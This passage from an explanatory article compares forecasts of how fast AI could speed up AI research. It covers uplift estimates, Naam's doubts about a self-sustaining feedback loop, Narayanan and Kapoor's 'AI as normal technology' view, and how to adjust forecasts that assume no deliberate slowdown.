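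Tadepalli also tests large uplifts by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. By his calculation, an uplift of 7 would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute, which he converts to an uplift of about 1.3. The survey compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and it covers a different company. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap between 1.3 and 10.

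His other objection is that METR studied AI research, so even if its findings are entirely correct, they don't show whether automated researchers could quickly build AI that surpasses experts in law or medicine.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, doubts that the loop can sustain itself. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to do so. As a simplified illustration, if every gain in AI led to a further gain one fifth as large, the total would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, which never exceeds 1.25. Progress would keep feeding itself only if each gain produced another at least as large. Naam still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and he concedes that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it.

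Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against Naam's argument, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence, and a bottleneck may not be visible until research reaches it.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a different step, from capable AI to a transformed society. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses "normal" to mean that people and institutions decide how and how fast to use the technology. The essay contrasts this view with treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. "Normal" doesn't mean unimportant, since the essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

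Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long chain of causes between a better model and its effects. Many of the limits lie outside the AI, in laws, organisations and the physical world, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects, and cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which was right about much of the technology and mostly wrong about society.

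The electric motor is the standard precedent for slow adoption. Companies sold it from the 1880s, but factories didn't use it widely until the 1920s, because owners first had to rebuild them around many small motors instead of one central shaft. The same pattern would explain why developers who adopted AI wrote far more code but released only about 30% more software.

In their latest statement, Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In their example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They also ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

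Narayanan applies the same reasoning to work inside AI companies. He expects that AI can take over any work people can specify as a task, while people do the work between tasks that is hard to write down. That human work would then limit progress even if every task were automated. He also warns that researchers who use similar models may converge on similar ideas, so each produces more while the field advances more slowly.

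The view is best supported for hospitals, courts and ordinary businesses, where there is good evidence of slow adoption. It is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model the day it finishes training, needs no regulator's approval for most experiments, and can reorganise its work around the model. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that the framework holds only until some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree more about whether the work between tasks will still need people than about what programs can do in 2027.

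### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project's dates also depend on a political condition. Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the November post, the group also urges companies to pause or slow down because it thinks they aren't on course to make such systems safe.

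Readers who want the overall probability of a milestone have to adjust forecasts that assume no slowdown. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall probability is 45%. If governments or companies slow development in response to the forecaster's warning, the milestone could arrive years late without proving the forecast wrong.
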